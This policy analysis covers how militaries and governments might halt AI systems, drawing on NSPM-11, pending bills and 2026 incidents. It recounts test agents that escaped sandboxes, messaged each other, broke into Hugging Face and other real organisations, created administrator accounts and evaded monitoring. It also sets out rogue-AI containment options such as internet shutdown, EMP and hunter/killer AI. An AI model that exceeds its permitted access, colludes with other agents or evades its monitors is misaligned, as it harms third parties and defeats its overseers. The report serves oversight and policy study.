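| Roll back | A stored older version that still works with current tools and data | Actions already taken, and faults the older version shares |
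| Continue without the vendor | A licence that outlasts the contract, engineers who know the model, and enough computers | A fault in the model itself |

These powers would answer the Pentagon's complaint about having to call a company in the middle of an operation. They go further than section 2(c), which takes away other people's means of disabling a system but does not require agencies to acquire all of these powers. If an agency ended a contract under the memorandum's termination rule, it might need the fourth power the same day.

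They also have drawbacks. A vendor will charge more for a licence that survives the end of the contract, and it may reasonably fear that storing extra copies of its weights makes theft more likely. Freezing a version conflicts with the order to supply the newest models without delay, although a unit could keep a frozen version as a reserve while it used the new one. The unit would have to practise with the frozen version, because an old model that nobody has run for a year is a poor reserve.

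A military can also continue without the vendor much more easily than without the model. A headquarters with its own copy of the weights and its own engineers could keep operating through a dispute with any company. If the model itself became untrustworthy, those preparations would only help the headquarters keep running it.

### The export controls of June 2026

The vendor rule restrains companies and adversaries but not the government, which can also cut off a model. In the month Trump signed the memorandum, export controls ended public access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The government later withdrew the controls. *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says the administration effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models in June while asking OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. It calls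 the result a "de facto" licensing scheme.

The government could do this through the company that offered the models to the public, without needing a switch inside them. When the government reversed its decision, the company could offer them again. Such an order is quick and reversible, but it works only on copies the company controls. It would not stop anyone from running stolen weights, and to stop a copy on an isolated military network, officials would have to give the order to whoever ran that network.

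The episode is weak evidence of what the US government would do about a model its own forces needed, because Anthropic and its customers lost the most from the controls and the NSA had separate permission to work with versions of Mythos. Allied governments have more reason to take notice, since the US government could disable a model hosted in the United States that their militaries relied on. If one of those militaries wrote its own version of section 2(c), it would have to treat the US government as one of the outsiders to guard against.

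### Bills before Congress

Several bills would add duties missing from the published memorandum, but none of those described here appears to have become law by early December 2026. The annual defence bill is the furthest along. The House passed its version on 22 July. According to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, that version would create a programme to identify, track, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Defense Department. A unit that found a fault could then warn others using the same model. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* reports that the House committee's version also had a framework for deploying AI models faster. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reports that the Senate committee added a department-wide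 system for deploying AI agents. Congress, like the president, wants the military to adopt AI quickly and to keep better track of what goes wrong.

The full Senate did not pass its version, because Democrats objected to the spending level and the war with Iran. Staff began merging the two versions in September anyway. In mid-November, the law firm Holland & Knight still thought the bill would probably become law (Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, 2026). In early December the bill was in final negotiations, and party leaders were reportedly considering attaching it to a government funding bill (Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*). It is not yet clear whether the compromise keeps the incident programme.

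A separate Senate bill from Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, would set reporting rules for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The companies would have to disclose who can access their model weights and any past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or took unprompted autonomous action. They would also have to report thefts of weights and other national security incidents within 72 hours of discovery, and material vulnerabilities or worrying conduct within seven days.

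This would offset part of the harm the vendor rule might do, since a company that couldn't disable its system would still have to report the problem. But the seven days begin only when the company discovers that a problem is material, so it could investigate a suspicion for weeks without telling anyone. Even seven days is a long time for a unit whose AI agent is changing a network every few minutes. A vendor also can't report faults that appear only on a classified network it can't see, though the House programme would help with those. The public record shows no further action on the Senate bill since October.

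The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July, covers AI developers in general. It would require them to plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept independent reviews. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office, lists fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). If such an order affected a system the Pentagon relied on, the stop would have federal approval but perhaps not the Pentagon's, and NSPM-11 does not specify whose approval counts.

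Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wants the FRONTIER Act to include explicit guidelines on containment. In Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, he says the bill so far assumes outside reviewers will ensure containment is in place. He began pushing for more after OpenAI's models broke out of a test in July and attacked Hugging Face's networks. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined bill in December. No hearing appears to be on the public record.

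Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, could conflict with the vendor rule. Sponsored by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, it would require developers of advanced AI systems to maintain ways of suspending them or shutting them down, which could include cutting off users. NSPM-11 says a vendor must not be able to disable a system troops depend on unless the government knows and approves. Congress could reconcile the two by exempting military copies, or by requiring the developer to hand the controls for those copies to the government. These bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers.

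## AI agents that acted outside their tests in 2026 and how they were stopped

Outsiders cannot watch a military try to stop an AI agent on a classified network, but in the summer of 2026 three civilian organisations had to deal with agents that had acted outside their tests. All three were testing how well the newest models could break into computers. AI companies run such tests before releasing a model to learn which safeguards it needs. They usually turn off the filters that block hacking, because the filters would hide what the model can do. This made the agents unusually dangerous. But experts were running them and no customer or soldier relied on them, so deciding to stop them was easier than it would usually be for a military.

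### OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's technical report, each agent was supposed to work separately from the others in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the public internet and the company's own systems.

Agents had broken both limits weeks before the attack. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a hacking test, but the people on call decided they did not need to stop the test. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Staff took the service offline the next day, revoked the agents' credentials, and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders who handled the outage did not realise how significant the messages between agents were.

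Agents were back on the internet on 8 July. Three days later they entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for material that would help them pass the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents in contact with one another, of which about 700 joined the attack.

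Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its AI-assisted monitoring flagged the activity, and the company cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to a summary by Dubach on his personal website. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had removed the intruder and informed law enforcement. It did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

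By then agents were also breaking into OpenAI's internal systems. A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, but nearly five hours later an agent was still able to create an administrator account. OpenAI began stopping the tests that day, and early on 20 July it removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Later that day, staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies concluded that they were probably investigating the same incident.

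OpenAI took longer to shut down the model that had driven most of the attack. By 23 July it had reportedly stopped all work involving that family of models and locked away the weights. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, it found and shut down the last version still in use, even though it had built the model itself and ran it on its own computers.

Most of these dates come from OpenAI. Wijk and his colleagues spent six days at the company, but their inquiry did not cover the earlier incidents during training or OpenAI's response. Still, a company has little reason to invent warnings it failed to act on.

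### The British and American tests with an open connection

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, set looser limits when it gave agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network. It kept the agents away from its own systems but gave them internet access so that they could download tools. It did not tell them to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave safely needed such an instruction.

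AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took 19 actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. The most serious was an attempt to add malicious code to a public software project, using invented people to vouch for the code. A human maintainer rejected it, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

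Nine of the ten runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21% of its 43 runs) and one involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3% of its 35). These rates are a poor guide to how the models would behave elsewhere, because one agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and later agents reused what it had left behind.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. They also disabled internal access to the most capable models. This was the fastest response of the summer, but nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself, so agents had already been acting outside the exercise for up to three days.

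Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs for similar behaviour after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest case was in April. The models were supposed to have no internet access and were told they had none, but the test machines were connected because Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other. The models mostly mistook the real systems for part of the exercise.

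Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests that day and identified the three breaches the next day. It notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed anything. One model had also published malicious software on a public site. Automatic security checks removed it after about an hour, but fifteen real systems had already run it.

The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 carried on, Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation, and a newer internal model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases, though it thinks they are consistent with newer models behaving better. A military would still need to be careful, because it regularly runs exercises designed to look like real operations. An agent that has been told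 a network is simulated may attack whatever it finds there, including real systems if the organisers have overlooked a connection to them.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported on 4 August that a second independent tester had found more incidents. Meta disclosed that its models, too, had hacked real systems during testing.

### Noticing took longer than stopping

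The table compares how long each operator took to learn of the problem with how long it then took to act.

| Operator | Breach began | Operator alerted | Delay before the alert | Response after the alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 July (internet), 11 July (Hugging Face) | 19 July | 11 days from internet access | Began stopping tests the same day; last version shut down after 10 days |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | About 3 days | All runs ended within an hour |
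| Anthropic | April | 23 July | About 3 months | All cyber tests stopped the same day |

The operators acted quickly once they understood what was happening, but in some cases little or no activity remained to stop. Anthropic's runs had finished long before anyone read the records. The attack on Hugging Face had faded before OpenAI knew of it. Wijk and colleagues found that activity dropped from 12 July, partly because many of the runs had ended, and Hugging Face then removed the intruder. AISI's response and OpenAI's defence of its own network are therefore better evidence that operators can stop an agent while it is working.

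OpenAI's delay was also partly a failure to decide. Its monitoring tool had detected the activity on 27 June, 22 days before the alert that led to the stop, and staff had linked it to the right test. In Chin and colleagues' terms for control, OpenAI had sensed the problem but chosen not to intervene. The company now acknowledges weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings. A military might find such weaknesses harder to fix, because secrecy rules can prevent people who see different signs of trouble from telling each other.

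Better monitoring should help. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that a system it has since introduced to check models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. At the time, OpenAI monitored many training runs this way, but not these tests. The estimate is plausible, although OpenAI made it after the incident, knowing what to look for.

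### What the test conditions change

All three organisations had switched off safeguards that ordinary customers would have had. OpenAI's agents also faced tasks that may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. At AISI, faulty instructions led some agents to believe that they could not finish without going beyond the exercise. Other agents went beyond it even though they had everything they needed to finish.

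OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software from its commercial products, and found that the model's tendency to attack outside systems could fall by a factor of more than 100. If this result holds up, ordinary use is much safer than the summer's tests. However, the experiments were preliminary and were run by the company that sells the products.

A military might deliberately recreate some of the dangerous conditions. A unit that attacks enemy networks needs a model that will hack, so it would want the filters off. Some of its targets will be impossible to enter. The unit would also want the persistence that made OpenAI's agents hard to contain, since an agent that stops at the first obstacle is of little use against a defended network.

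Eurasia Review describes an Anthropic report of 9 October on unintended actions by Claude, which included submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Several of the cases occurred during regular use rather than tests, although Anthropic said they had minimal real-world impact.

An isolated network would have kept the agents from reaching their victims in two of the three incidents. AISI's and Anthropic's agents used internet connections that were open, one by choice and one by mistake. OpenAI's case is more worrying for a military because its agents were not supposed to have a connection either.

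### What the companies paused

OpenAI moved staff to security and safety work and paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August, more than five weeks after the company discovered its part in the attack. OpenAI was also delaying the release of its next model, Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The company wrote that the work had come "at significant cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure.

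Anthropic stopped its cyber tests, as described above. The breaches also led to a temporary halt in training, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

The pauses were sacrifices for both companies, because a delay of several weeks can let a rival release a better model first. But the companies paused only work on future models and kept the ones their customers were using in service. OpenAI reported that the agents' activity had not affected the availability of its products. While tests are paused, a company also learns less about how dangerous its next model is.

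OpenAI staff let the test continue on 27 June, but the company has since made it easier to decide to stop. On-call staff are now expected to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds, and it eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

### Whether a military in combat could do the same

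A military at war could probably accept a pause like the one the companies accepted, because delaying a new model leaves troops with the one they already have. The pause would conflict, though, with the president's order to supply the newest models without delay. It would be much harder for a military to do what AISI did on 28 July, when it cut off its own staff's access to its best models within an hour. AISI could do this because a test can wait, whereas the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to stop using Claude.

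The 30-minute rule would also disrupt a military more than a research team. Suppose a command's monitoring system sends staff 40 severe alerts a month, one of them about a real breach. If staff can dismiss four-fifths of the 39 false alarms within half an hour, they have to pause the agent for about eight. At six hours a pause, the command loses the agent for about two days a month. A research team can tolerate that, but a command that relies on the agent to defend its network might not be able to. Its officers would be tempted to allow more time, or to let the agent keep working while they investigated, as OpenAI's staff did in June.

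The operator could withdraw an agent's permission to change anything instead of pausing it completely. The agent could still read logs and advise, so the defenders would keep part of what they need. This works only if the operator can withdraw permissions reliably, which is harder to ensure when agents can create administrator accounts for themselves, as OpenAI's did.

Hugging Face's experience gives a sense of what defenders would lose by switching off their AI during an attack. Its staff used AI models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task that would normally have taken days. Safeguards on the commercial models they tried first blocked their requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face ran an open model on its own computers instead, and now advises other defenders to have one vetted and ready before an incident.

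Such a reserve would make it easier for a military to stop a suspect model, as long as the reserve did not have the same fault. A unit without one might have to choose between trusting an agent that had exceeded its limits and responding to an enemy's agents at human speed. Most commanders would probably keep the agent running if the enemy's attack was doing visible damage and the agent was not.

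A military would also face a danger of escalation that the companies did not. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, asked readers to imagine that the model had come from a Chinese company, and concluded, "This would be an international crisis." OpenAI and Hugging Face did not establish whose agents had broken in until nine days later. If a military's agent broke into a foreign government's network, that government could retaliate before the military knew what its agent had done.

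### The US government's response

Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported on 5 August that the White House was responding at least partly by working with AI companies on safety measures it had not disclosed. The companies were offering ideas meant to keep their federal contracts, while lawmakers criticised the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc".

Secrecy may be justified if publishing the measures would help someone defeat them. But outsiders then cannot tell whether the measures apply to models on military networks, or whether anyone checks that the companies have carried them out. The government seems to have some influence over the companies, since they are concerned about their contracts. That influence is weaker when the armed forces need the models as much as the companies need the money.

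State officials acted more openly. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in late August, and other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents. The attack also prompted the push in Congress for containment rules in the FRONTIER Act.

Schneier asked why the government was not charging OpenAI under the main federal law against hacking. He compared the incident to the Morris worm, an experimental program that also escaped from a laboratory. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. If operators face no penalty for what their agents do by accident, they have less reason to stop a test early, though the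 threat of prosecution might discourage them from reporting accidents.

There appears to be no public report of a military suspending an AI system because of these incidents. The Pentagon added ChatGPT to GenAI.mil within days of OpenAI's technical report. That decision is easier to defend because the model that drove most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and ChatGPT runs with safeguards that the tests lacked. But the timing suggests that officials did not see the breach as a reason to wait.

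## What officials might do about an AI that its operators cannot stop

OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic were able to end their hacking tests in July 2026 because the agents ran on computers the organisations controlled. Officials would have fewer choices if an AI had spread to machines around the world and no single operator could stop it. Nobody has faced this situation. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers do not know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. The evidence comes from role-playing exercises and from studies of measures that no government has tried for this purpose.

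### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

In spring 2025 the research organisation RAND began running a two-hour exercise in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council. A facilitator played the national security adviser, and the group had to recommend a course of action to the president. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four sessions held over two months.

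In the first half, a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, officials know that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and started taking over factories. They do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

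The four sessions had 50 places. Current or former government officials filled 17, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. The mix ranged from a session of eleven officials to one with a single official and eleven analysts. Most of the serving officials were civilians, but several came from the military.

In every session, participants wanted to disconnect the machines most at risk but doubted that the government could do it. They did not know which machines those were, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical infrastructure sectors. They would also have needed help from the companies that build and run the machines, some of them abroad. Some participants wanted physical switches built into the machines in case a compromised one did not respond to commands. In two sessions, participants worried about how such switches would affect security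 and civil rights.

Participants also wanted to attack the agents but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that people would wreck equipment the country would need for its recovery.

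### Why the response depended on who was to blame

Participants wanted very different responses depending on who had carried out the attack. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought the United States and China would have to work together to lock down networks quickly. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

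Waiting for proof was also dangerous. Participants said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action, so the least informed might take the greatest risks. They looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of military command networks and isolating suspect data centres. Smith and colleagues call these "no-regret" options. The label is fair with regard to blame, but isolating a data centre could still cut a commander off from a planning system that runs there.

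The exercise also made attribution easier than it might be in reality, because the organisers told participants who was responsible after a week. OpenAI and Hugging Face needed nine days to work out whose agents were responsible even though they were willing to talk to each other, and a foreign military whose agent had escaped might say nothing.

### What a role-play can show

Participants in the exercise asked for a list of vulnerable systems, a way to analyse an unfamiliar AI quickly, and a plan written before the crisis, and they found that the government had no adequate version of any of them. Officials can start filling these gaps whether or not the scenario ever happens.

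The exercise cannot show how likely such an attack is, or whether any of the proposed measures would work, because the organisers decided what the AI could do. They deliberately emphasised loss of control. They also made small changes to the scenario and the options between sessions, so the four sessions were not identical. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAND has since run a different scenario in the series, about a virus generated by AI, ten times with 119 participants. Having more sessions and participants makes it easier to tell a common reaction from one group's habits, but people in a two-hour game still face no consequences for recommending drastic action.

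For a military that depends on AI, the exercise's main limitation is that the rogue agents did not work for any of the participants, so everyone wanted to get rid of them. A better test would give participants an AI that had run their supply system for a year, and then a reason to distrust it. A later set of exercises came a little closer. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), senior German, Dutch and French officials responded to criminals who were exploiting a fictional model called FlowGPT. A government had backed the model, which presumably gave the officials some reason to want to keep it.

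### A nuclear burst in space

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines whether an electromagnetic pulse or either of two other measures could stop a rogue AI. The United States might take any of the three alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. Vermeer, who had earlier co-written the Robot Insurgency report, assumed that the AI had spread across the world, or soon would, and that it threatened the survival of the US government and the well-being of people everywhere. A less extreme threat would not justify the damage these measures could do.

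Officials might explode a nuclear weapon high above the Earth to destroy the computers the AI runs on, or at least to cut off their electricity. The explosion would send out a pulse that creates sudden high voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. These voltages can destroy electronics, and a slower part of the pulse can damage the power grid.

A single burst could affect more than a million square kilometres, but its pulse would be strong over only about 100,000 of them. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 bursts, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The bursts would also have to be separated by a pause, and nobody knows how long. Buildings weaken the pulse as well. One with metal siding and no windows can cut its strength to a tenth, and large data centres may be among the better-protected buildings.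 Vermeer thinks nobody could know how well the attack would work without carrying it out.

The attack would also damage the power, communications and computers that people would need to keep fighting the AI. The Pentagon has standards for shielding its critical command facilities, so some of these facilities might survive. But if the rogue AI was a military model running inside one, the shielding would protect it too.

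This option carries the highest risk of nuclear retaliation, because the bursts would look to other governments like the start of a nuclear attack. Vermeer says that the United States would have to communicate its intentions credibly beforehand, but a country planning a real first strike would send the same reassurances. Frankel's proposal for stopping a stray missile would have let the threatened country watch the missile being destroyed, but this option offers no such evidence because the weapons are supposed to explode.

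Vermeer concludes that a nuclear burst may not be viable, because all the necessary conditions are extremely unlikely to hold together. If officials know where the AI is running, they would do better to cut the power to that data centre or region.

### Shutting down the internet

A global internet shutdown would leave the computers intact but make it harder for the AI to copy itself and coordinate its copies. Vermeer considers three ways to shut down the internet, which a government could combine.

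The first option is to disrupt routing. The internet consists of about 200,000 separately run networks that exchange information about which addresses each can reach. If the largest backbone companies all withdrew this information at the same time, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. The US government might be able to cut the country off from the rest of the world by compelling the American companies, but most of the backbone companies are probably based elsewhere. Automatic monitoring might also reverse the change.

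The second option is to disable the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of this system. Nine of these organisations have their headquarters in the United States, which makes it easier for the US government to act. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would probably still work for about a day after a shutdown. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly.

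The third is to disconnect undersea cables and the buildings where networks exchange traffic. There are more than 1,000 such exchanges and over 600 active or planned cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and certain groups of cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic, but satellites and private links would still carry some. Vermeer thinks it would be physically impossible to disconnect everything in time.

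An internet shutdown would harm the military along with everyone else. Vermeer lists military functions, finance, public safety and industrial controls among the things that depend on the internet. A headquarters might still be able to use its own isolated network, but it would lose contact with many suppliers and civilian agencies. Because an isolated network does not depend on the internet, the shutdown would not stop a rogue model running on it.

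Vermeer discusses nuclear retaliation only in connection with the burst. The risk from an internet shutdown seems much lower, but a nuclear-armed government that suddenly lost its undersea cables could mistake the loss for the start of a war. The US government would then have to explain what it had done while many of the usual means of communication were down.

Vermeer concludes that attacks on the internet's routing or domain name systems might be feasible, at least for a while, but that a capable AI could probably find ways around them. Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would still have to find and delete every copy while coordinating without the internet.

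### Sending AI against AI

Vermeer's third option is to release specialised AI programs that pursue the rogue AI from computer to computer. One kind, "digital vermin", would copy itself onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. The other, a "hunter/killer" AI, would find and delete the rogue AI's copies.

Both would have to be good at breaking into computers. Digital vermin would also have to adapt quickly enough to survive the rogue AI's attempts to remove them. Ideally they would include an off switch for use after the crisis, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it to disable them. Strategic Air Command similarly worried that an enemy might trigger destruct commands fitted to its missiles.

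A hunter/killer AI would have to be capable enough to beat the rogue AI and still obey people. Vermeer suspects that these requirements may conflict, since the restrictions that keep it obedient could make it lose. More computing power might make up for this, because the hunter/killer AI's operators could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal what it could.

Success would depend on whether the hunters could delete copies faster than the rogue AI made them. The table starts with 10,000 copies and uses invented rates. Each hour the copies multiply, and the hunters then delete a share of the total.

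| Growth per hour | Share deleted per hour | Time until less than one copy remains |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | Never, because the number keeps growing |
| 10% | 12% | About 12 days |
| 2% | 12% | About three and a half days |

A small difference in the hunters' speed determines whether they succeed, and slowing the rogue AI's spread helps a great deal. That supports Vermeer's suggestion that officials combine his options, using AI tools first, then internet restrictions to limit the spread, and a nuclear burst only as a last resort. But the restrictions could also slow the hunters, which need the internet too. If a shutdown cut the rogue AI's growth to 2% an hour but left the hunters able to delete only 1% of the copies an hour, the number of copies would still grow.

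The programs could also harm the military's own systems. Digital vermin would take up computing power that the Pentagon says is already short. If the rogue AI was a copy of a commercial model that troops also used, the hunters would have to distinguish stolen copies from authorised ones with identical weights. A mistake could leave a headquarters without its model in the middle of an operation.

Both kinds of program would enter computers in other countries, whose governments might see this as a cyberattack. The risk of nuclear retaliation would be most serious if the programs got into systems that control nuclear weapons. Vermeer judges that AI tools are more likely to work than his other two options, but he calls the tools highly speculative and warns that people could lose control of them too.

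### Containing the AI before removing it

Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre or isolating part of a network. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, includes them in a broader scheme for catastrophic incidents, which first separates incidents by whether people could regain control. People need a response plan for incidents where they could regain control only at extreme cost. Where they could not regain it, no response will help, and only preparation beforehand to keep recovery possible is useful. For example, engineers could build robots that need cryptographic permission to operate, and power stations that people can always shut down by hand.

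Where recovery is possible, the response has two stages. The first is containment, which takes away what the AI needs to act freely, such as data centres, networks, robots, factories or electricity. The AI may survive this, so officials must then remove the threat before they relax the containment. This second stage can take much longer than the first, as the clean-up after the agent.btz infection of 2008 showed.

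Gruetzemacher also separates accidents from cases in which an AI is working against people. In an accident, several AI systems might react to one another too quickly for anyone to intervene. He recommends automatic cut-offs for accidents, like the rules that halt share trading when prices fall too fast. The cut-offs should be quick to reset once people have fixed the problem. Against a hostile AI, officials would take increasingly severe steps and keep each one in place until they had confirmed that the threat was gone. The table gives examples of both approaches.

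| Extent of the shutdown | Accident | Hostile AI |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0: no more than one data centre | Automatic off switches and human checkpoints | Closer monitoring and isolation of the system |
| Class 1: some critical infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, and division of national networks | Network shutdowns and denial of computing power |
| Class 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries | Shutdown of power and production |

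AISI's response in July 2026, when it ended its test runs and isolated the machines, would count as Class 0. A Class 2 shutdown could affect billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water. Gruetzemacher thinks officials should be extremely confident of the threat before ordering one, though he admits they may not be able to reach that confidence quickly. He would use hunter/killer AI mainly to remove the threat, because it cannot immediately cut off what the rogue AI depends on.

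The scheme sensibly starts with measures that do less damage, but it leaves out how officials would detect and verify an incident, which they would need to do to choose a column in the table. Gruetzemacher describes accidents that resemble hostile action. If officials mistake a hostile AI for an accident and reset the system, they let the AI back in. The RAND participants similarly could not tell who had attacked them.

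Automatic cut-offs would avoid some of this delay because somebody sets them up in advance. Gruetzemacher wants a cut-off to disconnect the AI by default if anyone tampers with the cut-off. That works well for a stock exchange, which can close for an hour, but in a missile defence unit it gives the enemy a reason to tamper with the cut-off.

Gruetzemacher argues that leaders will authorise a shutdown more readily if they know that the country has enough food, medicine and backup power to get through it. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that developers prepare rapid and flexible containment measures, and Stix and colleagues want developers to have emergency plans that are easy to put into effect.

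### When the response depends on the AI

One of Gruetzemacher's examples of an accident is "slow capture", in which a society relies on AI for so long that people lose essential skills or cannot collectively decide to shut it off. An automatic cut-off would not help much, because people could no longer cope with suddenly losing the AI. A headquarters could face the same problem on a smaller scale if its AI did work that officials needed to respond to the loss of control.

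| What the AI does | If staff stop it | If they leave it running |
|---|---|---|
| Manages communications | Orders to isolate machines may not arrive | It could read, delay or alter the orders |
| Defends the network | Other intruders may get in before people take over | It keeps its access to the machines it protects |
| Analyses the evidence | Officials wait longer to learn who is responsible | It could mislead them, deliberately or by mistake |

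Officials would probably have to secure their communications first, since they need them to coordinate everything else. In one RAND session, participants pointed out that the rogue AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so they wanted a separate system they could trust. For a military, this would mean radios or lines that the AI has never managed, and regular practice in using them.

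Cyber defence is harder to separate from AI. In every RAND session, at least some participants argued that defending against AI attacks would require AI defences. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) recommends that policymakers bring AI into cyber defence responsibly. This is good advice if AI stops more attacks than people could, but a military that follows it loses more when it has to switch its defences off.

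Suppose the rogue AI's copies increase by 10% an hour, as in the first two rows of the earlier table. If an investigation takes six hours with the AI analyst, it ends with 1.8 times as many copies as at the start. If people need 72 hours to do the same work without the analyst, there could be about 950 times as many. A real AI might run out of machines it could enter long before that, but even a much smaller difference would tempt officials to keep using an analyst they had reason to distrust.

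That would be most dangerous when officials are deciding who is to blame. An AI analyst that wrongly blamed China could push them towards war with the country whose help they needed. It would not have to be hostile to do this, as the false report about the Chinese ship showed. Stix and colleagues also warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into giving them more permissions. Officials in a crisis would be under pressure to agree if the AI told them it needed wider access to stop the attack.

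Officials could reduce the danger by keeping logs that the AI cannot change and having a different model check its conclusions, though the second model might share the first one's faults. RAND participants noted that most AI expertise is in private companies, so the government might need their help. But a vendor's engineers would need time to get access to a classified network, and officials would have to trust them with evidence about a failure that might be the vendor's fault.

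### The US–China incident channel

Participants in every RAND session thought they would need international cooperation against a rogue AI, including from China, and wanted a private line to Beijing in place before a crisis. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The main difference is that the American statement uses the term "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI".

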